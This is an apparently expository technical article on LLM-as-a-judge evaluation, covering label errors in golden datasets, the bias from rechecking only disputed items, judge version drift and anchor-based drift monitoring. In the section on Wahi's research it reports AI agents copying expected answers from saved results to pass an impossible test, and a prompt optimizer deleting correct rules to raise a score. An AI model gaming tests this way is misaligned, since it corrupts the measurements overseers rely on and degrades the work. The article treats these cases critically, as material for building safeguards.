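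Databricks' hosted edition of MLflow adds version tracking and links between records and their original interactions, according to *Evaluation Datasets*. But each record has only one correct value per field, as Databricks' *Collect structured human feedback with review queues* explains. If experts split seven to three over a reply, the team must store the split as a single value or keep the individual labels elsewhere.

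Other tools cover some of these gaps. Potato's *Judge Calibration* describes a workflow in which people label a random or stratified sample without seeing the judges' verdicts, while the software stores each judge's verdict, confidence and repeated answers separately. The rules described in Potato's *Automation Rules* can attach a reason and a sampling rate to each route into review. Comet's Opik platform lists how many items each new dataset version added, changed or deleted. If a judge's score falls just after a team adds 200 disputed cases, the team can use that list to check whether the new mix of cases explains the drop before rewriting the judge.

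## Wrong labels in golden datasets, and the bias of rechecking only disputed ones

A wrong reference label lowers the score of a judge that gives the correct verdict and raises the score of one that makes the same mistake. Teams usually look for wrong labels among the items where the judge disagrees with the label. This corrects many labels but misses mistakes the judge shares, so the judge's score tends to be too high.

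### How labels go wrong

The rule that combines reviewers' ratings can produce a wrong label even when the reviewers are careful. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* explains that *TRUE*, a project that put several datasets of factual errors into a common format, used different rules for two sets of news summaries. In SummEval, three experts scored each summary's consistency with its source from 1 to 5, and TRUE labels the summary consistent only if all three gave it a 5. In QAGS-C, three experts marked each sentence yes or no, and the majority decides. If each expert mistakenly marked down 5% of good summaries, independently of the others, the first rule would mislabel 14% of good summaries, while a majority vote on the same ratings would mislabel less than 1%.

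Some reference labels come from a model. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a benchmark on which judges rate code quality from 1 to 5. Senior engineers scored 15 directories of code. A language model, tuned until its scores were within 0.3 points of theirs on average, scored the other 39. Wahi admits that this gives a model the authority that the paper argues against. A judge that resembles the labelling model may repeat its errors and have them counted as correct.

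Even when the label is correct, a test can also fail a good answer if it requires one particular wording. In Wahi's contract tests, an AI agent had to quote the offending passage. The quotation passed only if the words it shared with the reviewer's passage made up at least half of all the words found in either passage. If the reviewer had marked 40 words and the agent quoted only the 18 of those words that mattered, the overlap would be 18/40, or 45%, and the agent would fail.

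### What wrong labels do to a score

Let a be a judge's true accuracy on a pass/fail task and ε the share of wrong labels. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the label errors,

measured accuracy = a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε.

The first term covers items on which the judge and the label are both right. The second covers items on which both are wrong, and therefore agree, because there are only two possible verdicts. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a judge with a true accuracy of 90% scores 86%, and a perfect judge scores 95%. Differences between judges also shrink slightly, so a true lead of 5 points appears as 4.5.

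The damage is much greater where failures are rare. Suppose a golden dataset has 900 good answers and 100 bad ones, and reviewers mislabel 5% of each:

| | Label: pass | Label: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 855 | 45 |
| Bad answers | 5 | 95 |

Of the 140 answers labeled "fail", 45 are good. A perfect judge would pass those 45 and so seem to miss 32% of failures. If the developers then revised the judge to fail those 45 answers, they would make it reject good answers.

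### The deleted tax rules

An automatic system can make such a revision without anyone noticing. Wahi ran systems that repeatedly rewrite an AI agent's prompt to raise its test score, mostly for agents that review contracts. Professional contract reviewers provided the labels for the compliance tests. Each record held a clause, the reviewer's decision on whether it broke the rules, the passage the reviewer flagged and a written reason.

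An import program converted these records into golden labels. If a record's metadata lacked a particular string, the program labeled the record "non-violative", even when the reviewer's comment explicitly described a violation.

One affected agreement lacked tax clauses that its jurisdiction requires, but the program labelled it compliant. The agent under test correctly pointed out the omission. The LLM judge compared this answer with the label and marked it as a false alarm.

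The optimizer then treated the correct answer as a fault to repair. In Wahi's design, a cycle of optimization works as follows:

1. One language model reads the failed cases and diagnoses the cause.
2. A second model drafts a small change to the agent's prompt.
3. If the change passes several checks, the software applies it and reruns the cases.
4. The software keeps the change if the pass rate has not fallen.

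The optimizer deleted the tax-compliance rules from the prompt. This made the agent's output match the wrong label, so its score improved even though it became worse at reviewing contracts.

Wahi's paper proposes a set of safeguards called PROCTOR, but a wrong label could get past most of them. Before applying a change, the software checks that it contains few edits and examples, doesn't tell the agent to use tools, and keeps the prompt in the right format. A short edit that deletes a correct rule can pass all these checks. Another language model, the Teacher, reviews the change, but it works from the same failed cases with the same wrong labels. PROCTOR also hides some cases from the optimizer, but if those cases came through the same import program, the harmful edit could raise the score on them too.

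### A test case that no honest agent could pass

Another of Wahi's contract tests had 47 cases, one of which had a wrong reference answer. It required the agent to flag a single full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal compliance violation. No sensible reading of the contract supports that answer, so an agent that judged every case correctly would pass only 46, or 97.9%.

Some agents still passed all 47 because they had access to files, found saved results from earlier runs and copied the expected answers. When Wahi removed the file tools and the saved results, the score fell to 68.1%. The agents' success on the impossible case had revealed the cheating, because only an agent that had seen the answer could pass it.

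Wahi now plants such "canary" cases, and a perfect score triggers an audit before anyone trusts the result. A team that copies this idea should leave the canaries out of the reported accuracy and keep them out of the data given to any optimizer, because the optimizer might otherwise add a rule about full stops to the agent's prompt.

### Checks before a label enters the dataset

Simple checks could have caught the import bug before any agent took the test. A program can hold back contradictory records for a person to read, such as one labeled "non-violative" that contains a flagged passage or a comment describing a violation. An import program should also write "unknown" when a field is missing, rather than choose a label. Another simple check is to compare totals. If reviewers recorded 60 violations and only 45 appear in the dataset, something went wrong between review and the dataset.

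People should also compare a random sample of imported labels with the reviewers' original comments. If a bug has changed 5% of the labels, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one changed label.

These checks would not catch the full-stop case if its author really did type a full stop as the answer. To catch such errors, the team can have an expert solve each new case without seeing the reference answer, then recheck any case where the expert's answer differs from it. A program can also flag expected answers that are only one character long.

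The last chance to catch a wrong label is when an optimizer proposes deleting a rule. If a person has to read the cases behind every proposed deletion before approving it, the reviewer's comment on the missing tax clauses would reveal the mistake.

### Rechecking two hallucination datasets

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* measured how often labels were wrong when a model contradicted them. Two of the researchers read every conflict between the dataset's label, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in QAGS-C, but only the first 100 in SummEval:

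| | QAGS-C | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 235 | 1,600 |
| Conflicts | 41 | 242 |
| Conflicts reviewed | 41 | 100 |
| Agreement between the two reviewers before discussion | 87.8% | 83% |
| Old labels overturned | 22 (54%) | 78 (78%) |
| Overturned where both models contradicted the label | 15 of 21 | 55 of 63 |
| Overturned where one model did | 7 of 20 | 23 of 37 |

So a label was more likely to be wrong when two models contradicted it than when only one did. The direction of the disagreement mattered even more. When a model reported a hallucination in a summary labelled consistent, the reviewers changed the label in 16 of 17 cases in QAGS-C and 56 of 61 in SummEval. When a model found no hallucination in a summary labelled as hallucinated, they changed it in only 6 of 24 cases in QAGS-C and 22 of 39 in SummEval.

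On QAGS-C, the new labels raised GPT-5 Mini's accuracy from 86.0% to 90.2% and Gemini's from 87.7% to 96.2%, so Gemini's lead grew from 1.7 points to 6.0.

The effect on SummEval is much less certain. The paper estimates that GPT-5 Mini's accuracy rose from 88.7% to 91.0% and Gemini's from 86.9% to 90.7%, assuming the 142 unreviewed conflicts would turn out like the first 100. But its counts imply larger gains. Among the 100 reviewed items, GPT-5 Mini matched 27 of the old labels and 65 of the new ones, while Gemini matched 10 of the old and 82 of the new. Applying those proportions to all 242 conflicts would raise GPT-5 Mini to about 94% and Gemini to about 98%, putting Gemini ahead. The first 100 conflicts also may not have been typical of the rest.

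Some of the overturned labels may have been right. The reviewers saw the old label along with each model's explanation and the passage it flagged, and such suggestions can sway people. If the reviewers still disagreed after discussion, the study used the majority of five labels, two of which came from the models whose accuracy it was measuring.

Nobody reread the 194 QAGS-C summaries on which both models agreed with the label. If ten of those labels were wrong, both models would also be wrong on those items, and each model's accuracy would fall by 4.3 percentage points. GPT-5 Mini's would return to 86.0%.

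### How rechecking disputes inflates a score

The size of this bias depends on how many mistakes the judge and the labels share. Suppose a pass/fail dataset has 1,000 items, 50 of which are mislabeled, and a judge errs on 100 items, so its true accuracy is 90%. Reviewers recheck every item where the judge's verdict differs from the label and always find the correct answer.

If the two kinds of error are independent, the judge errs on 10% of the 50 items with wrong labels, which is 5 items. On these, the judge and the label give the same wrong answer, so no dispute arises. The judge is right on the other 45 items with wrong labels. Its remaining 95 errors fall on items with correct labels, and both are right on the last 855. The table compares this judge with one that is equally accurate but shares 30 of the label errors:

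| | Independent errors | 30 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and label both right | 855 | 880 |
| Only the label wrong | 45 | 20 |
| Only the judge wrong | 95 | 70 |
| Judge and label both wrong | 5 | 30 |
| Score on the original labels | 860 (86%) | 910 (91%) |
| Disputes that reviewers read | 140 | 90 |
| Score after the recheck | 905 (90.5%) | 930 (93%) |
| True accuracy | 90% | 90% |

After the recheck, each item in the second row counts as a point for the judge. This raises the independent judge's score from 860 to 905 points, or 90.5%, which is very close to its true accuracy. The other judge's score rises from 910 to 930 points, or 93%.

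Suppose the team then tests a new judge on the dataset that the second judge helped to repair. The new judge is also right 90% of the time, but makes independent errors. The dataset still has 30 wrong labels. The new judge matches 90% of the 970 correct labels, or 873, and 10% of the 30 wrong ones, or 3, so it scores 87.6%. Although the two judges are equally accurate, the second judge appears to be 5.4 points better, compared with 5 points before the recheck.

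Suppose a dataset of N items has L wrong labels, and the judge makes the same error on s of them. The judge's original score is too low by (L − 2s)/N, or too high if that is negative. A perfect recheck of the disputed items leaves the score too high by s/N. The recheck therefore brings the score closer to the truth only if the judge shares fewer than a third of the label errors, which means 16 or fewer when 50 labels are wrong. Even when the recheck makes the score less accurate, it improves the labels. If the judge shares 30 of the 50 errors, for example, the number of wrong labels falls from 50 to 30.

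If reviewers also rechecked the labels that the new judge disputed, most of the problem here would be solved. Only the three wrong labels that both judges had matched would remain, and each judge would score 90.3%. Real judges share many mistakes, so a second judge would usually uncover fewer of the remaining errors than in this example.

A team that only wants to know which of two judges is better can avoid the bias by rechecking every item on which the judges disagree with each other. Items on which they agree cannot affect the gap between their scores.

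### The dispute over discrepant analysis

Medical researchers argued about the same problem in the 1990s. New tests that amplify DNA could detect chlamydia infections that were missed by the older method of growing the bacteria in cell culture. When researchers used culture as the reference, these correct detections counted as false positives. Many researchers therefore used discrepant analysis. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) defines it as accepting a result if the new test and the reference test agree, and using a third test to decide if they don't.

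Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, a two-page article in *The Lancet*, argued that researchers should not use it to evaluate tests. It overstates a new test's sensitivity (the share of infected people it detects) and its specificity (the share of uninfected people it clears), even if the third test is perfect. The reason follows from the definition. With a perfect third test and independent errors, the final classification is wrong with probability

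η(1 − Se₁)(1 − Se₂) + (1 − η)(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂),

where η is the share of people who are infected, Se is sensitivity, Sp is specificity, and the numbers stand for the new test and the reference test. This is the chance that both tests make the same mistake. In the judge example with independent errors, it is 0.10 × 0.05, or 5 items in 1,000.

*Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates* (1998) replied by examining discrepant analysis of chlamydia tests, which retests people who are positive on the new test and negative on culture. It found that this biased specificity only slightly, and generally less than using culture alone did. Its conclusion about sensitivity was more cautious, as the result depended critically on whether culture ever gave false positives.

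An example makes both findings easier to see. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are infected, culture detects 70% of infections, and the new test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. The tests make independent errors, and the third test is perfect:

| Method | Estimated sensitivity | Estimated specificity |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 90% | 99% |
| Culture alone, no false positives | 90.0% | 96.1% |
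| Discrepant analysis, no false positives in culture | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Culture alone, 1% false positives | 79.9% | 96.1% |
| Discrepant analysis, 1% false positives in culture | 85.0% | 99.0% |

Discrepant analysis corrects the specificity almost completely in both cases. If culture has no false positives, the sensitivity comes out too high because the three infections that both tests missed are not counted. With 1% false positives, it comes out too low, because nine uninfected people have a positive culture. The new test is correctly negative for nearly all of them, but nobody retests them, so they are counted as infections that the new test missed.

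Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, disputed the claim that the bias in specificity was small. The two sides can get different results because the size of the bias varies. According to *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, the bias is usually upward, its size depends on the accuracy of all three tests, and the estimate of sensitivity is especially biased when few specimens are abnormal.

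Failures of an AI system are often rare too, so a small bias in a judge's overall score can conceal a large one in the share of failures it catches. On the support company's golden dataset, judge B passes 40 of the 100 bad answers and fails 20 of the 900 good ones. Suppose the reviewers had also passed 20 of those 40 bad answers, and the company then rechecked every dispute:

| Judge B | True value | After rechecking disputes |
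|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 94% | 96% |
| Bad answers passed | 40 of 100 (40%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |

Raw agreement is only two points too high, but B appears to miss a quarter of the failures when it really misses two-fifths.

In its nonbinding *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medical tests, tells manufacturers not to estimate accuracy from results revised in this way. The agency knew of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by resolving only the disagreements, even when the third test was the best available method. It recommends applying that method to all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, then adjusting the estimates for the sampling.

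The same remedy works for the judge that shares 30 label errors. If reviewers read a random 300 of the 910 items where it agrees with the labels, they should find about 10 wrong labels, which implies about 30 among all 910. Subtracting those 30 from the judge's 930 points gives 900, or 90%. This estimate is no longer biased upward, but it is rough. With 10 errors in 300, the 95% interval for the true accuracy runs from about 87.5% to 91.5%.

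Two more of the FDA's warnings apply to LLM judges. Repeating the new test or the reference test to settle a disagreement gives no useful information about accuracy, so a judge's second run shouldn't decide whether its first was right. The reference also shouldn't incorporate the result of the test being evaluated. The five-way vote in the hallucination study did this, but only on items where the reviewers could not reach a consensus.

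### JEV's blind recheck

*JEV-as-a-Judge* comes closer to the FDA's recommendation. The researchers took 990 items from three benchmarks and selected all 163 on which JEV, GPT-6 or both disagreed with the label. They added 20 controls on which both judges agreed with the label. A team member then labelled all 183 items without knowing which were controls.

The protocol called for a second human reviewer, but the team used a language model, Claude Fable 5.1, instead. One of the paper's authors decided the 39 items on which the model and the first reviewer disagreed. A person therefore chose every final label, but nobody reread the items where the model had made the same mistake as the first reviewer.

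| | RewardBench | JudgeBench | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 400 | 350 | 240 |
| One judge contradicted the label | 29 | 69 | 10 |
| Both judges contradicted the label | 14 | 15 | 26 |
| Of these, label wrong / right / undecided | 5 / 4 / 5 | 1 / 4 / 10 | 24 / 1 / 1 |
| Controls on which the reviewers confirmed the label | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 6 of 6 |
| JEV's accuracy, old and corrected labels | 92.3% → 93.0% | 78.6% → 78.6% | 87.5% → 95.8% |
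| GPT-6's accuracy, old and corrected labels | 93.5% → 95.2% | 93.1% → 93.7% | 86.7% → 98.3% |

A label isn't necessarily wrong when two judges both disagree with it. On HaluEval, where the task is to check an answer against supplied evidence, such labels were nearly always wrong. On JudgeBench, the reviewers found one wrong label among 15 and could not decide on ten, for example because both answers were acceptable.

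The corrections also changed the ranking on HaluEval. JEV led GPT-6 by 0.8 points on the old labels and trailed it by 2.5 points on the corrected ones. This comparison is more reliable than either judge's measured accuracy, because the reviewers read every item on which the judges disagreed.

The controls give some protection against the bias in the accuracy figures. The reviewers confirmed 18 of the 20 control labels, overturned none, and could not decide the other two, both on JudgeBench. If they had contradicted many of the controls, this would have shown that the agreed labels were unreliable or that the reviewers were applying a different standard.

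Twenty controls are too few to measure how many of the agreed labels are wrong. HaluEval had 204 items on which both judges agreed with the label, and the reviewers read six of them and confirmed all six labels. If 39% of the 204 labels were wrong, there would still be about a 5% chance of that result. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% are wrong, the reviewers would have to read about 150 controls and find no errors. The researchers acknowledge that their recheck was not a random audit, and they present the corrected accuracies as a test of how sensitive the results are to label errors, not as new measurements.

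## Drift in the judge, the system, the rules and the dataset

The support company calculates its corrected pass rate from judge B's verdicts on the week's answers and B's error rates on the golden dataset. If the corrected pass rate falls from 90% to 86%, the assistant may have become worse, but a change in the judge, the customers' requests, the grading rules or the golden dataset could also cause the fall.

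### Five changes that can move one score

The company can tell these changes apart by taking several measurements. It can have judge B regrade an anchor set, which is a fixed set of old answers with human labels. It can also put a fixed list of questions to the current assistant and have B grade the new replies. The table shows which measurements can move if only one thing changes:

| Change | B's pass rate on live traffic | B's match with the anchor labels | B's pass rate on new replies to fixed questions | People's pass rate in a random audit | B's score on the latest golden dataset |
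|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version of judge B | Moves | Moves | Moves | Still | Moves |
| Changed assistant | Moves | Still | Moves | Moves | Still |
| Different requests from users | Moves | Still | Still | Moves | Still |
| Revised grading rules, given to judge and reviewers | Moves | Moves | Moves | Moves | Moves |
| Refreshed golden dataset | Still | Still | Still | Still | Moves |

If the company gives a revised rule to its reviewers but forgets to update the judge, only the random audit moves.

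An unchanged judge can also become less accurate when the assistant or the requests change, because more of the answers are of a kind it grades badly. The anchors can't reveal this, but Netflix's weekly test and Meta's repeated audits can, because they compare the judge's verdicts with people's on fresh items. When the share of first drafts that pass falls and stays low, Kong and colleagues at Netflix take it as a sign of a fault in the writing model, not of judge drift. A stricter judge would also lower that share, so the team would need to regrade some old drafts to rule out drift.

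### What a new judge version can do

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had old and new versions of several judges score the same 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All five changes of version shifted the average score by more than chance would explain:

| Change of version | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
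| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would think its students' essays had become much worse. It could not detect the problem from the correlation with human scores, which was 0.51 for the old version and 0.53 for the new one. Regrading the same 20 essays with both versions would detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays.

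Sunkavalli also tested a correction that measures how much each version's scores differ on average from human scores on 100 essays, then subtracts that difference. This removed the false 133-point decline on average, and the remaining error was within 13 points in 95% of trials. Individual verdicts can still be wrong after the average is corrected. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before a similar correction. Afterwards, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%.

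Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish three effects of a new version, each with its own remedy. They compared old and new versions of open models on the same research proposals:

- Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 on weak, average and strong proposals alike. A team can calibrate such a judge by adjusting its scores, although an adjustment explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual scores changed.
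- Gemma 4 was harsher than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. No single adjustment can fix this, so the team has to rescore the old items or keep the old judge.
- Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it still wrote specific comments on each. The team should not use it for this task. It did not collapse in this way on code reviews.

Zhang and Yang propose checking for these problems with about 200 calls on a few dozen anchors before a new judge goes live. In their test of the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the two versions disagreed on 12.5% of pass/fail decisions for the 48 anchors and 33% for the larger pool of proposals. Calibration lowered the second figure to 19%. The anchors understated the change, possibly because half of them were proposals deliberately chosen to be clean or flawed. Anchors should therefore include plenty of borderline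 cases.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive MiniMax releases on four datasets and found no significant difference in accuracy between one release and the next. But verdicts can change even when accuracy doesn't. If a new version corrects 30 old errors and makes 30 new ones, its score stays the same, but 60 verdicts have changed. A team should therefore count the changed verdicts as well as compare the scores.

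### People revise their standards while grading

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which nine industry practitioners used a tool for building automated checks and graded a language model's outputs. The model had to extract the names of people, companies and other entities from tweets. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also changed their criteria, which the researchers call criteria drift.

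Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants, for example, had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke this rule, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Several participants changed earlier grades. One twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with their previous grades.

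People's criteria may not settle with more practice. Shankar and colleagues argue that people adapt their standards to the outputs they see, so a new model or prompt can make those standards shift again. The study was small and each session was short, so it can't show how long the drift lasts.

Participants in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also adapted and expanded their criteria after reading outputs. The paper leaves open whether their standards had really changed or they were reacting to the particular outputs. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) assumes that users' criteria will drift and presents Attune, a scoring tool that helps them work out their criteria from examples.

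A team can apply a revised criterion to a fresh random sample to check whether it is useful beyond the outputs that inspired it. To measure drift in its reviewers' standards, the support company could mix 50 previously labeled answers into their queue each month. Some labels will change in both directions because reviewers are not perfectly consistent. If 12 answers go from pass to fail and only two go the other way, the reviewers have probably become stricter.

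### Why a growing golden dataset doesn't reveal drift

Suppose a judge is right on 900 of the 1,000 items in a golden dataset. The team then adds 500 easier items from new traffic, and meanwhile the judge gets worse:

| Items | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Original 1,000 | 900 right (90%) | 880 right (88%) |
| Added 500 | | 475 right (95%) |
| Whole dataset | 90% | 90.3% |

The judge's overall score rises slightly even though the judge has become worse on the original items. Reviewers may also have changed their criteria since the first items entered the dataset, so the added labels can reflect a new standard. The team can detect the judge's decline only by having it regrade the original 1,000 items and comparing the results with the original labels.

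### Li's anchor method

In Li's monitoring system, a cheap judge grades every item, a stronger judge grades a sample, and an alarm goes off if quality on any topic appears to fall. The stronger judge can also change, so Li adds a second alarm that uses an anchor set:

1. Before monitoring starts, people label the anchors. The original judge then grades all of them, which gives its average gap from the human labels.
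2. After every few new items, the current judge regrades one anchor chosen at random.
3. The software compares the new gap with the original average and updates a running total of evidence that the judge has changed.

A change in the assistant can't affect the anchors, because their text and labels are fixed. The judge can disagree with people as long as the average gap between them stays the same.

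The gap is rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

g = (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2.

If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, g is 0.5 when the judge agrees with the label, 0 when it fails a good answer, and 1 when it passes a bad one. Judge B fails 20 good answers and passes 40 bad ones in every 1,000, so its average gap, g₀, is 0.51.

The evidence starts at 1. To watch for a harsher judge, the software multiplies it after each regrade by

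1 + λ(g₀ − g),

where λ controls how strongly one result counts. The software may choose λ from earlier regrades but not from the current one. With λ fixed at 1 for simplicity, the evidence is multiplied by 1.01 when B agrees with the label, by 1.51 when B fails a good answer and by 0.51 when B passes a bad one. If B hasn't changed, the average multiplier is

0.94 × 1.01 + 0.02 × 1.51 + 0.04 × 0.51 = 1,

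so the evidence has no tendency to grow. A theorem proved by the mathematician Jean Ville in 1939 then limits the chance that the evidence ever reaches 20 to 1 in 20, however often anyone checks it. A second total, with the sign reversed, watches for a more lenient judge. The chance of a false alarm from either is therefore at most 10%.

Suppose a new version of B starts failing about a fifth of good answers:

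| Regrades so far | Agreements | Good answers failed | Bad answers passed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 16 | 3 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 30 | 24 | 5 | 1 | 5.1 |
| 40 | 31 | 8 | 1 | 18.8 |
| 41 | 31 | 9 | 1 | 28.3 |

The evidence passes 20 at the 41st regrade, and the alarm goes off. If the company regrades one anchor for every five new answers, the alarm goes off after 205 new answers, or a few hours of traffic.

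A common alternative is to run a z-test on the most recent gaps after every regrade and raise an alarm when the result is significant at the 5% level. Each test adds another chance of a false alarm, and in Li's simulations this procedure raised one on 75% of streams of chatbot answers in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the anchor method.

The anchor method can miss a judge that becomes worse in both directions. If a new version of B failed 60 good answers and passed 80 bad ones per 1,000, its accuracy would drop from 94% to 86%, but its average gap would still be 0.51. The company could catch this by keeping separate totals for good and bad anchors. With four totals instead of two, each would need a threshold of 40 to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 10%.

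### Blaming the system or the judge

A harsher judge lowers the scores of live answers too, so it can set off the system alarm before the anchor alarm. Li's rule therefore waits for a set number of items, called the guard window, before it blames the system:

- If neither alarm goes off, the verdict is no drift.
- If the anchor alarm goes off before the system alarm, within the guard window after it, or alone, the verdict is that the judge changed.
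- If the system alarm goes off and the anchor alarm doesn't follow within the guard window, the verdict is that the system changed.

Suppose the guard window is 300 items and the system alarm goes off at item 600. If the anchor alarm follows at item 735, the rule classifies the change as judge drift. If the anchor alarm hasn't gone off by item 900, the rule classifies the change as system drift. When both the judge and the system have changed, the rule still reports only judge drift, because a changed judge makes the system alarm unreliable. The team then has to fix the judge and check whether the decline remains.

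Li tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 items, built from real judges' scores, with a change after item 300. In the first test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro. With 200 anchors and one regrade for every five items, the monitor raised an alarm in all 60 runs on chatbot answers, typically about 500 items after the change. Two of these alarms probably came before the change, since a separate comparison in the paper gives a detection rate of 97%. On summaries, it detected the change in 50 of 60 runs.

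The replacement, which Li calls a version bump, was a swap to a smaller model. The new judge was also more lenient, and the system alarm reacts only to falling scores. These runs are therefore weak evidence of how well the rule identifies the source of a change, even though it never attributed one to the system.

In the second, harder test, the judge stayed the same but received a stricter prompt, which lowered its scores, and in half of the runs the system also got worse. With a guard window of 300 items, the rule correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries. With a window of 50, it was correct in 91 of the 120 runs on chatbot answers.

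A small anchor set can cause a change in the judge to be mistaken for a change in the system. Li also simulated a harsher judge with only 50 anchors and one regrade for every 20 items. The system alarm usually went off long before the anchor alarm, and with a window of 50, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the system in 98 of 120 runs on chatbot answers.

The main setup cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge grade everything. Of that 64%, the cheap judge accounted for 12.5 percentage points, the strong judge's sample for about 30 and the anchors for 20. A setup that cost only 21% as much missed most declines in the system. Most of the human work comes at the start. For the support company, reading each of 200 anchors twice would take 400 readings, less than half of one week's budget.

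### When the frozen labels become wrong

Anchor labels are correct only under the rules reviewers used to assign them. Suppose the company decides that any answer about a return must specify who pays the postage. Of its 200 anchors, 30 are about returns, and 15 of those are labeled pass but don't mention postage. Under the new rule, those 15 should be labeled fail.

If the company updates judge B's instructions and B starts failing these answers, the anchor alarm may go off. The alarm would correctly detect a change in the judge, but the company wanted that change. Developers who "repaired" B to match the old labels would undo the new policy.

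The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If the company tells its reviewers about the new rule but doesn't update B's instructions, B will keep matching the old labels and the anchor alarm won't go off. The company can discover that B is out of date only by comparing B's verdicts with those of people who grade by the new rule.

Li acknowledges that the method needs new labels when the standard changes. The company should do the following:

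- Reviewers relabel all 30 anchors about returns, not just the ones that B now fails, without seeing B's verdicts. They should also check a random sample of the other 170, in case the rule affects more answers than expected.
- The updated judge regrades the whole anchor set to establish a new average gap, and the evidence starts again from 1.
- Reviewers relabel the affected items in the golden dataset, the examples in the judge's prompt, the hidden tests for raters and the sample that the company used to set its escalation threshold.

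The company should keep the old labels with their rubric version. It can then run the old and new instructions on the same anchors and compare both with each set of labels:

| | Matches old labels | Matches new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Old instructions | 188 of 200 (94%) | 173 of 200 (86.5%) |
| New instructions | 176 of 200 (88%) | 185 of 200 (92.5%) |

In this example, the new instructions make B fail 12 of the 15 answers that omit postage. B's agreement with the old labels drops by six points, which could look like drift, but its agreement with the new labels rises by six.

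A judge may not follow a revised rule. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of grading criteria for health conversations without changing the answers. The judge should have reversed its verdict every time, but did so in only 16.8% of cases in one set and 32.2% in another. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty despite a manual check. Even so, a team that changes a rule should test the judge on items whose correct label has changed.

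### When to recalibrate a judge

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, tested two ways of deciding when to revise a judge's prompt. They had judges score 500 turns of customer-service conversation, one after another, for bias, toxicity and personalisation. Human ratings were available immediately for every turn. After turn 214, the mix of scores changed abruptly, though the judge model stayed the same.

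The judges' prompts could be revised only after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, so the first revision after the shift came about 50 turns later. The table shows how much three of the methods reduced the judge's error on one type of stream, compared with its original prompt. A negative number means the revised prompt did worse.

| Judge and what the method revised | Before the shift | Just after it | After the next revision | At the end |
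|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, scoring guide | 58.0% | −12.1% | 10.8% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, instructions and then examples | 50.6% | 20.5% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemma 4, rules and examples | 58.7% | 31.3% | 45.8% | 51.0% |

The revised scoring guide had probably become too specific to the earlier conversations. Across all types of stream, all 12 tested combinations of judge and method ended with lower error than the original prompt, but in ten of them the advantage remained smaller than before the shift.

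The other approach revised the prompt whenever the average error over recent turns reached a limit. Kleinkop and colleagues tried windows of 20 and 50 turns and limits of 0.4 and 0.6 points on the five-point scale. The most sensitive setting, with 20 turns and a limit of 0.4, worked best. For the method that revises the scoring guide, it lowered the average error over the whole stream to 0.47, from 0.53 on the fixed schedule. The least sensitive setting did slightly worse than the schedule, at 0.56. Reacting quickly reduced the error, but it required more revisions and therefore more computing.

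The support company couldn't simply copy the sensitive setting, because its reviewers read only a tenth of the answers. If its trigger used disputed answers, B's error rate would always look high, since B is wrong on a quarter of them. The trigger should use randomly chosen answers, and a window of 20 would still be too short. Suppose the company revised B's prompt whenever B made four or more errors in 20 random readings. With 300 such readings a week, the company would make a needless revision in about one week in three, even if B's accuracy stayed at 94%. Larger windows or an evidence total like Li's would prevent most of these revisions.

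Every revision also creates a new judge. The company should test it on held-out items and remeasure the average gap on the anchors before relying on it.

### Linking two versions of a golden dataset

When a team refreshes a golden dataset, it should score the same judge on the old and new versions. Any difference then comes from the dataset, apart from small variations between runs. Suppose the company removes 100 of its 1,000 items, relabels some of the remaining 900 and adds 300 new ones. Judge B gets these scores:

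| Items | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 900 shared items | 850 right (94.4%) | 862 right (95.8%) |
| 100 removed items | 90 right (90%) | |
| 300 added items | | 225 right (75%) |
| All items | 940 of 1,000 (94%) | 1,087 of 1,200 (90.6%) |

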